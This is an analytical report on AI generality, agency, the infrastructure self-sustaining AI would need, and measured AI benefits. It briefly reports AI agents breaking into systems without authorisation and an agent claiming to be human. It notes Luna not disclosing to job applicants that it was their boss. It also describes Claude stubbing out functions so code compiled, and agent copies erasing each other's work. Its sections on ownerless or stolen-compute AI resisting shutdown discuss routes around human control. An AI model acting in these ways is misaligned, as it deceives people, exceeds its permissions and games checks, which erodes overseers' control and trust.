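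Tools for measuring whether a system stays the same over time are still crude. Lassiter and Bent describe an index, proposed by McCants, that measures the distance between a system's internal states when it receives the same input at two different times. A small distance should mean that the system has stayed the same, but their survey treats a low value as a sign of instability. Until researchers resolve such problems, agents' behavior across many tasks is probably better evidence than this kind of index.

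### Goals that nobody assigned

Coding agents choose many of their own sub-goals, but only to carry out tasks that people gave them. Lassiter and Bent also describe the Functional Intentionality Test, which rates this kind of initiative from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 acts only when prompted, one at level 3 starts multi-step plans on its own, and one at level 4 keeps directing itself across different contexts. A coding agent seems to be at about level 3. According to the survey, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

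The most advanced uses of AI fit this description. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI to develop more AI, and reported in November that the work was going roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Yet The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in control and used the models largely as research assistants. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, but even these could serve a goal that Anthropic had set.

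In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went well beyond their instructions and broke into computer systems without authorisation. An agent can do such things by pursuing its assigned goal too far, so these incidents don't prove that the agents had goals of their own. Suppose a courier runs red lights to deliver a parcel by noon. The delivery is still the employer's goal, although the employer never wanted anyone to drive that way. If the employer cancelled the delivery, the courier would have no reason to keep driving like that. A courier who kept heading to the same address after the cancellation, or who went there whatever the job was, would have a goal that the employer had not assigned.

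The same test can apply to AI. If an agent stops its unauthorised activity when people withdraw the task, it was probably taking the task too far. If it continues, or seeks the same outcome in many unrelated tasks, that is evidence of a goal nobody gave it. The difference matters for prevention, even if it matters little to the victims. Clearer instructions and tighter permissions may stop an agent that overreaches, but they would be much less reliable against one that had a different goal and had learned to get around them.

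The distinction is not perfectly sharp. If agents treat security barriers as obstacles in one task after another, they have a persistent tendency that no user asked for. This tendency isn't a goal, since it affects only how the agents pursue their tasks. But several such tendencies together could make a system behave much as if it had a goal of its own. Whether the goal would really be its own is part of the dispute about borrowed goals, which no capability test can settle.

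### The capabilities in late 2026

The verdicts below apply to the best systems with a good harness. The capabilities at the top of the table are enough to make a system an agent in the engineering sense, while those at the bottom matter more for agency in the demanding sense.

| Capability | State | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and acting | Met in software | Agents use computers, files and websites, with some errors |
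| A model of the world | Partly met | Agents predict many results well, but all eight models in one test were weakest at checking causes |
| Planning and judgement | Partly met | Strong when software can check the result, weak at work such as designing evaluations |
| Reliability on long tasks | Partly met | 50% horizons of 16 hours or more, but 80% horizons are much shorter |
| Memory within a project | Partly met | Notes and long inputs work for hours or days, less well for months |
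| Learning during use | Unmet | The model itself normally stays fixed until developers retrain it |
| Awareness of its own situation | Partly met | Confidence about single steps, but a fragmentary picture of its own abilities |
| Goals that persist within a task | Partly met | Agents keep a goal for hours, but their behaviour varies between attempts |
| Goals nobody assigned | Not shown | Agents choose their own sub-goals and sometimes overreach, but people set the tasks |

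## What infrastructure would an AI system need to act on its own?

An agent with all of these capabilities would still need computers to run on and a way to pay for anything it buys. How much infrastructure it needs depends on which of two things people usually mean by "acting on its own".

In delegated action, an AI system pursues a goal people set, using resources they supply and can withdraw. An employee with a company credit card has a similar kind of independence. A self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence without people. This is more like living off the land without ever buying a tool, which hardly anyone manages.

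Hendrycks and colleagues list self-sustaining AI separately from AGI. They leave physical abilities such as motor skills out of their AGI score because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". A system could therefore score 100% and have no way to replace a broken fan in its own server.

When an AI system acts on its owner's behalf, the owner can supply any infrastructure it lacks. A self-sustaining AI would have to obtain all of that infrastructure itself and keep it when people wanted it back.

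### Connecting an agent to other software

The first requirement is computing power. Most of the leading models run on computers that their developers own or rent, and customers pay for what they use. If the developer closes a customer's account, any agent that relies on the model through that account stops. Some models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them elsewhere. This removes the developer's control, but the agent still depends on whoever owns the computer it runs on.

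An agent also needs connections to other software. To link 5 agents to 20 services without a shared standard, developers might have to write 5 × 20 = 100 separate connections. A shared standard reduces this to 25 adapters, one for each agent and each service. The best-known such standard is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), gives agents a single way to connect to outside tools and data.

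According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent discover another, negotiate permissions, exchange messages in a fixed format and keep track of a long task. An agent organising a conference could use it to find a hotel's booking agent, ask for 40 rooms and hear back when the hotel confirms them. The two agents may come from different companies and use different models.

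For two agents to communicate, their messages have to arrive, and the agents have to use the same format and give the same meaning to the terms in it. Shared meaning is probably the hardest to guarantee. Two agents can agree on "delivery by Friday" in correctly formatted messages even if one uses "delivery" for when the goods leave the warehouse and the other for when they arrive.

There are also several competing standards, including protocols from IBM and Microsoft's NLWeb, which lets people and agents question a website in ordinary language. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites a community group at W3C, the web's main standards body, that lists three main obstacles for agents: the absence of standard protocols, data locked in separate systems, and the friction of using interfaces between people and machines. These obstacles slow agents more than they stop them, since an agent that can operate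 a computer can often use an ordinary website.

*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) suggests that one can regard interactive tools as agents with low autonomy, and agents as tools with higher autonomy. This makes sense for a protocol designer, because both receive a request and return a result. The comparison also shows that a protocol contributes little to agency in the demanding sense, because it gives a system more things to do and more partners to do them with but doesn't give it a goal of its own.

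### Identity and payment

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines "agent infrastructure" as systems and shared protocols outside agents that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. It has three functions: attributing actions to particular agents, users or others; shaping how agents interact; and detecting and remedying harmful actions. The first function matters, for example, to a hotel that receives a booking from an unknown agent and wants to know who will pay.

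Suppose an office manager's agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100. An attribution system would let the supplier identify the company responsible. A rule that shapes interactions could hold any order above $20,000 until a person approves it. If the order went through anyway, one remedy might be a standard way to cancel it before the chairs shipped. Chan and colleagues point out that much research tries to make agents safe by changing their behaviour directly, for example by training them to follow instructions. External controls can still work when that training fails.

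The simplest way for an agent to pay is to use its owner's card, and the bank then treats its purchases like any others on the account. Companies have also designed payment schemes for agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, attaches to a purchase a digitally signed record of what the user authorised, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200. The seller can check the authorisation, and the parties have evidence in a dispute. Coinbase's x402, from the same year, uses a web status code that means "payment required" and had long been neglected. A website quotes a price, the agent's software pays in digital currency, and the website releases the data.

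The two schemes suit different degrees of independence. A signed authorisation has to come from a user, so it fits an AI acting on that user's behalf. A digital-currency wallet requires only a secret key, which software can hold without a bank's permission, so this is the part of the payment system where an AI would depend least on an owner. But a wallet is of limited use for paying rent or electricity bills, because most landlords and power companies want money from a bank account, and banks have to identify their customers.

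### Contracts, property and liability

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own property, sue anyone or owe a debt, but this does little to stop it from acting on someone else's behalf. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a contract for the person or company using it, even if nobody reviewed the deal. The user also takes on any resulting liabilities. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal found it remarkable that the airline seemed to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

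An AI with no person or company behind it could not make a valid contract, and some legislators want to keep it that way. Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024.

Companies are legal persons, though, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US company law might let software control one. Someone would set up a limited liability company with themselves as the only member and an operating agreement that commits it to follow a particular program's decisions, then leave the company. The company could still own property and make contracts, and the program would make its decisions. Laws like those of Idaho and Utah might not prevent this, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI.

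One objection is that many states dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Defenders answer that a carefully written operating agreement may be able to override this rule, but that would be a weak basis for a company that had to last indefinitely. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, has warned that such companies would be especially suited to crime, since nobody could imprison the program in charge. His warning is a good reason to forbid them, but it doesn't show that they couldn't exist.

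The practical obstacles seem greater to me than the wording of the statutes suggests, but this report should not assume they are insurmountable.

Banks ask who owns and controls a company before they open an account, and a legislature could close any loophole once somebody used it. A person who owns an ordinary company and does whatever an AI recommends would give the AI most of the same powers without clever legal drafting, although that person could change their mind.

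### Electricity, chips and robots

Electricity is fairly cheap for an AI that has money. A server that draws 10 kilowatts all year uses 10 × 24 × 365 = 87,600 kilowatt-hours, which costs $8,760 at 10 cents each. Producing that electricity without people would be harder, because people run the power stations and repair the cables. Solar panels would reduce the dependence on a grid, but they wear out, and people run the factories that make them.

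Hardware is a severe problem for an AI that has to run indefinitely. If an AI started with 1,000 chips and 5% of the working ones failed each year, it would have about 600 after 10 years and about 77 after 50 without replacements. A warehouse of spares could keep it going for decades, but eventually it would need new chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the machines that print their finest patterns come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Both rely on long chains of suppliers. To operate without people, an AI would have to replace a large part of the industrial economy.

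Robots could in principle do this work. They already do repetitive jobs in factories and warehouses, where people have arranged the space to suit them. Finding a leak behind an unfamiliar pump is much harder to automate. Robots also need spare parts and chips, so a self-sustaining AI would need robots to maintain the factories that make robots and their parts.

None of this has to be automated for delegated action, because the owner pays the electricity bill and people do whatever physical work the job requires.

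### An AI-run shop

Andon Labs, a start-up founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, has been testing how much of a real business an AI agent can run. It began with Project Vend, a partnership with Anthropic in which an agent called Claudius ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Claudius lost money at first. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it sold engraved tungsten cubes, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts.

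Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says its agents used tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and judgement, and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. Andon Labs tried to curb the discounts by making Claudius answer to a second agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that the business eventually became profitable, though perhaps only because customers had tired of asking for deals.

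In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, prices, opening hours and logo, and did the banking and bookkeeping. The shop is a detailed example of which infrastructure an AI can handle and which people still provide.

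Luna relied on outside computing power. Andon Labs paid Anthropic for the use of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening and Claude Fable 5 by July. The shop, its records and its goal stayed the same when the model changed.

People also handled most of the legal side. Petersson said his company had signed the lease and helped with "legal matters like permits and stuff", according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs legally employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay. The shop's homepage nevertheless advertises Andon Market as the city's "first AI-owned boutique", and Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market."

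The shop's legal owner is Vendings and Stuff, a company that Andon Labs fully owns, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Claudius had used the same name for its vending business. An AI chose the company's name and an AI manages its shop, but the company is not Bayern's legal shell, because Andon Labs can close it whenever it likes.

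Luna hired people for physical work. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. A contractor built the furniture and shelves. Luna also advertised for shop staff, interviewed about 20 people and hired some of them. Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) notes that they still need people for the tasks AI can't do.

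Andon Labs staff influenced even Luna's decisions, including the one to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training for months but had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. The company wrote that Luna had "needed a nudge" (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2026).

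A second system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule, so that staff can step in. Luna's action is delegated in almost every respect, because people set the goal, supplied the money and kept the power to take it back.

### Why the shop lost money

Reports disagree about how much the shop has lost. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) puts the loss at $62,000 in four months and blames late rent and overly generous leave, but gives no source. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) says that just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left after about five months, a drop of just under $40,000. Huxiu may have mistaken the money left for the money lost, or it may have included the AI bill of about $20,000, which Andon Labs had to pay.

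The fall in the budget probably understates the loss. If the shop's revenue of about $20,000 went back into the budget, Luna spent just under $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would cost $37,500, and the AI bill brings the total to $57,500. That leaves about $2,500 for stock, furniture and wages, which is far too little, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately.

Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It took about $130 a day, roughly the cost of the AI that managed it, leaving almost nothing for rent, stock or wages. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a similar problem. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days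 the AI costs at least as much as the café takes.

Some of Luna's mistakes were expensive. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then listed them for sale, and once left the shop closed for three days because it had scheduled no one to work. It was also a lenient manager and gave no warning for 27 cases of lateness. Petersson approves of its kindness to staff but says more ruthless models made more money in tests. The errors match what Andon Labs found a year earlier, when it blamed weak planning and a tendency to please people.

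But the losses are an imperfect measure of Luna's ability. The shop is in an expensive neighbourhood, and its founders never expected it to make much money. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, and nobody ran a second shop on the same street with the same budget and a human manager. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, acknowledged after 13 days that novelty brings people in only once.

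### Does missing infrastructure keep AI in check?

Some people find it reassuring that AI has no body, no legal standing and no money except what people give it. They argue that a system dependent on people for everything can't do much that people don't want.

The usual reply is that an AI can get people to act for it. To get a wall painted, Luna needed a phone and a way to pay, but not a robot. An AI that is persuasive enough might not have to pay. People also do not always know that they are working for an AI, and those who don't know can't object. SFist reports that Luna did not tell its first two employees at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss.

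Defenders of the safeguard can answer that people can withdraw their support. Andon Labs can cancel Luna's card, Anthropic can close the account, and employees can resign. This answer is convincing here because Andon Labs watches Luna closely and would lose little by closing the shop. How well the safeguard works elsewhere depends on who would have to withdraw.

Workers are usually easy to replace. Suppose an AI tries to hire a painter, and 90% of painters would refuse to work for it. If it asks 20 painters, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Refusal by individuals would do little unless almost everybody joined in. A supplier with few competitors has far more power. If only one company runs the model, that company can stop the AI by refusing to run it. Chip manufacturing is concentrated in a handful of companies, which gives them similar power over any AI that has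 to last for decades.

Suppliers also have to notice that something is wrong and be willing to accept the losses that come with withdrawing. Andon Labs guarantees its employees' pay, so nobody loses their livelihood if Luna fails. If thousands of jobs and customers depended on a firm's AI, the firm might hesitate much longer, even after a serious warning.

An AI could also run on stolen computing power, which would not require a supplier's consent. Agents broke into computer systems in several incidents in 2026. The machine's owner could still switch the AI off after finding it, so theft might keep it running for a while but would not make it self-sustaining.

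Leaving infrastructure unbuilt can also make people less safe. If there is no way to identify agents, they will use their owners' passwords and accounts, and it will be harder to tell who or what caused any damage. The attribution and remedy systems that Chan and colleagues propose would help people stop an agent. A reliable way to reverse an agent's transactions would add a check on AI, although bank accounts with no responsible owner would remove one.

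The hardest case, which lies between the two thresholds, is an AI with no owner that earns enough to rent computers and pay people for whatever else it needs. It would not be self-sustaining, because it would stop if everyone refused to deal with it. But no particular person would have the job of stopping it, and each supplier would see only an ordinary customer who paid on time. The main obstacles today are that AI-run businesses struggle to make money and that someone has to own the accounts. The first could change fairly quickly, without any change in laws or treaties, if models become cheaper or better at business.

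### What each threshold still lacks

AI systems that act on people's behalf are now limited more by poor reliability than by missing infrastructure. Luna had a payment card, a lease and staff, but people still had to remind it of its own rules and step in over employment law. By contrast, an AI system that had to sustain itself would lack nearly all the infrastructure it needed outside software.

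| Layer | Delegated action | Self-sustaining AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Met: the owner pays | Unmet: Andon Market's revenue would barely have covered its AI, even with no other costs |
| Tools and other agents | Met, though standards compete | Largely met, since the same protocols would work |
| Identity and payments | Met through the owner's accounts | Partly met: software can hold a digital-currency wallet, but bank accounts need an identifiable owner |
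| Legal standing | Met: the owner has the rights and the liabilities | Unmet: AI is not a legal person, and a company without members might not last |
| Physical work | Met by people the owner or the agent hires | Unmet: people still run power stations, make chips and repair robots |
| Defence against being shut down | Not required | Not shown: owners and suppliers can cut off the systems described here |

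## Which benefits of AI need neither generality nor agency?

The argument's third claim assumes that the benefits people already get from AI come from systems that are neither general nor agents. One way to test this is to take benefits that researchers have measured, identify what kind of system produced each one, and ask whether a narrower or more closely directed system could have done the same.

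### Protein structures

AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment often took a year or more, according to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's own account of the system's first five years. *Computer-aided drug discovery* gives AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, and says over 3 million researchers have used it.

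The number of users doesn't show how much the predictions help them. Hassabis and colleagues cite an Innovation Growth Lab analysis that found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new experimental structures. DeepMind supported the analysis, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the method and the report. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, an economics paper, finds instead that the overall rate at which scientists determine structures by experiment has hardly changed. Both findings could be correct if the most productive laboratories were also the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, because the 40% difference would then mostly reflect which researchers use it.

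AlphaFold seems to have changed how scientists work out protein structures from X-ray measurements. They usually start from a rough guess at the protein's shape. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that AlphaFold now supplies this guess for over half of new structures that don't resemble any already solved by experiment.

AlphaFold's record in drug discovery is mixed. In one search for compounds that activate a receptor called TAAR1, 18 of the 30 candidates chosen with AlphaFold's structure worked, compared with 7 of 32 chosen with an older method. But *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, which describes this search, also reports that AlphaFold's structures are no better than older models for predicting how a drug will sit in a protein, and worse than experimental structures. One reason is that a protein often changes shape as a drug binds to it. Even AlphaFold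 3, which models the protein and the drug together, gives only a snapshot, according to *The fusion of artificial intelligence and omics*. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists further difficulties with proteins in cell membranes, which about half of today's drugs target.

AlphaFold is about as narrow as a useful AI system can be, and it would not predict protein shapes any better if it could also book a laboratory or order chemicals. To overcome its weaknesses, developers seem to need better data about how proteins move more than they need a broader or more autonomous system.

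### Breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides some of the best evidence for any medical use of AI, because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software as Transpara, a neural network that only analyses mammograms.

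Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Standard screening takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so a 44% cut leaves 112, which means about 88 of the 100 mammograms had only one reader.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily good. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

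Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did find fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but chance could easily explain the difference. The margin of error ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the researchers showed what they had set out to show, that AI was not more than 20% worse, but not that it was better.

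Gommers and colleagues did find a significant improvement in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches:

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 73.8% without it. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. So if some of the extra cancers were harmless, part of the improvement wouldn't have helped anybody. This is less worrying because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, meaning able to spread. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so AI didn't increase false alarms.

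None of this benefit required general intelligence. A hospital could direct the software even more closely by letting it mark suspicious areas but not decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists might still find the extra cancers, but the hospital would lose most of the saving in their time, because that saving comes from letting the software decide.

### Weather forecasts

In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a machine-learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based model. The physics-based model uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AIFS instead predicts those changes from patterns it learned from past weather records. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS outperforms the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones,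 and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

Needing little computing power is especially useful because forecasters run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the outlook is. In July 2025, ECMWF introduced a version of AIFS that produces 51 such forecasts. ECMWF says this version is over ten times faster than the physics-based system.

AIFS is not better at everything. Lee's *Comparison of AI Weather Predictions and Traditional Numerical Weather Predictions* found that it struggled with changes in wind speed, and that a detailed regional physics model remained better for short-range forecasts. Both weaknesses matter to anyone who runs a wind farm. AIFS also still depends on a physics-based process to estimate the current weather, from which each forecast starts, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*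 (2025) explains that models of this kind learn mostly from data that physics-based systems helped to produce. ECMWF therefore could not simply switch off the older system. But these limitations concern physics and fine detail, and the ability to do unrelated tasks, such as writing contracts, would presumably not help AIFS predict gusts.

### Assistants that answer

A general-purpose assistant is harder to evaluate than a weather model because people use it for many things. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reviews studies of generative AI in programming, customer support, law, consulting and writing. Most of these studies found that generative AI made people 15% to 50% more productive, and most tested chatbots or autocomplete tools that suggest text as a person types.

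Gains on a single task can shrink over a whole job. Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions from 160,000 programmers. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US, but that the programmers' output rose by only 3.6%. AI must often have written code that people would have written themselves in about the same time. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* adds that less experienced programmers used AI the most, while the gains went to experienced ones.

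Some studies found no benefit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a public-sector study that detected no significant change and another study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The second study tested early coding agents, so it is evidence against agents as well as assistants.

A specialised system might do any one of these jobs just as well. A company could train a model to answer questions about its own products, much as Drexler imagined separate services for separate tasks. But somebody may want to translate a lease, fix a spreadsheet and understand a blood test on the same afternoon, and nobody will build a separate system for every such request. This benefit therefore depends on breadth, though not on human-level ability at everything. It doesn't depend on agency, because the user decides what to do with each answer.

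### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. They sometimes forgot, or released it twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. But Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig.

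In May 2026, he had Claude do it in 11 days. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The first complete translation did not work at all. Claude worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then fixed failing tests until Bun passed its entire test suite, which makes over a million checks.

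Sumner often had to intervene. Early on, several copies of Claude disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or erased unsaved changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, Claude made some code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such shortcuts. He usually changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand, so he supervised the project closely without approving each step.

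The rewrite seems to have improved Bun. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster in his tests. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one used 0.6. The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting Sumner's time. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released, so he isn't a neutral witness. But Willison found signs of the new Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supports the claim that it is in everyday use.

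Translating between two programming languages is a narrow task, and a conventional translation program could probably have handled much of the routine work. It would have struggled with the rest, such as deciding which part of Bun should be responsible for each piece of memory, because the original code often didn't specify this.

A more closely directed AI could have done the job, but much more slowly. The project took 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes). Approving each one, at an optimistic five minutes apiece, would have taken Sumner 565 hours, or about 14 working weeks. That is still far less than three engineers' work for a year. But he says the realistic alternative to the 11-day rewrite was not to do it at all, and he might also have decided against a slower rewrite.

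The project was also unusually well suited to AI because it started with a more complete specification than most software projects have. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

### More code, but not as many more products

A study by He and colleagues examined a more ordinary case, a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. They counted pull requests from 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before adding it to the shared code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, they attribute a rise of about 46% to AI. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that were not statistically significant,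 though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The company did not have to undo changes more often, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later. He et al. could not measure the value of the extra code.

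Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside a developer, and autonomous agents that complete an assigned task without supervision. Developers who adopted all three made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases, the versions that users can install. New apps became more common in most of the app stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not rise.

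Their explanation is that code is only one ingredient of a product. People also have to decide what to build, review it and release it, and code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. For a single stage of production in which the two matter equally, this gives:

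output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling both would raise output to 2, but doubling only the code would raise it to 1.21, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why a large increase in code can produce so few extra products.

The same data helps separate the value of acting from the value of acting unsupervised. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents by 20%. If these effects multiply, they come to 32%, which is about the whole increase for all three tools. Autonomous agents therefore seem to have added more code but hardly any releases. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Autonomous agents increased commits by 36% in projects that had not used AI before, but by only 3% in projects that already used an AI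 code editor. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows for anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The code became more complex in both kinds of project.

These studies cover public projects and mostly older models, so they may miss the value of agents inside companies. A project like Bun's rewrite would also count as a single release, even though it improved a program with millions of users.

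Agents are less necessary for mathematics than for software development, because a model can produce a proof by reasoning alone, as in OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It is less clear whether such proofs require a general model, because a system trained only for mathematics might do as well if its developers spent as much on it.

### Sorting the benefits

The last column shows what people would lose if they used only narrower or more closely directed systems than the one that produced the benefit.

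| Benefit | Kind of system | What a narrower or more closely directed system would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Narrow, predicts | Nothing: AlphaFold is already narrow |
| Breast screening | Narrow, scores and marks mammograms | Most of the saved reading time, if the software could not decide how many radiologists read each one |
| Weather forecasts | Narrow, predicts | Nothing: AIFS is already narrow |
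| Help with varied questions | Broad, answers | Help with requests too rare to have their own system |
| Everyday software | Broad, acts | Little without unsupervised agents; perhaps two thirds of the extra releases without any agents |
| Rewriting Bun | Broad, acts for days | Speed, and possibly the whole project |
| Mathematical proofs | Broad, reasons at length | Little without the ability to act; unknown without breadth |

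Current evidence links generality to one kind of benefit, help with a wide and unpredictable mix of tasks. It links autonomous action to another, finishing large jobs of thousands of steps when software can check the result and people would take too long to approve each step. The evidence for this second kind comes mainly from individual projects such as Bun's, and the best-known account of that project comes from an employee of the company that sells the AI.

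The evidence for narrow systems is stronger partly because they have been around longer. The MASAI trial enrolled its first participants in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. A general-purpose model is usually out of date long before such a trial could finish, so the lack of equally good evidence for agents doesn't show that their benefits are small. But better cancer screening and weather forecasts are already possible without general AI or autonomous agents.

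## Can the benefits be pursued apart from the later concerns?

Some of AI's benefits come from systems that are neither general nor agents, such as software that reads mammograms or predicts the weather. These benefits can be pursued separately only if researchers and governments can advance such systems without advancing the ones people worry about. Several prominent computer scientists more or less took this possibility for granted in the 2010s, when almost every working AI system was narrow.

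### The case for separation

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the popular dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy", in an article quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He compared an AI that acts for its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations. In a later lecture, he gave the example of AlphaGo, which had beaten a world champion but didn't know it had won. He called it a savant, intelligent in a narrow sense but not autonomous. He thought people expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because the intelligence they are familiar with is human. Etzioni (2016) also complained that predictions of doom often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents.

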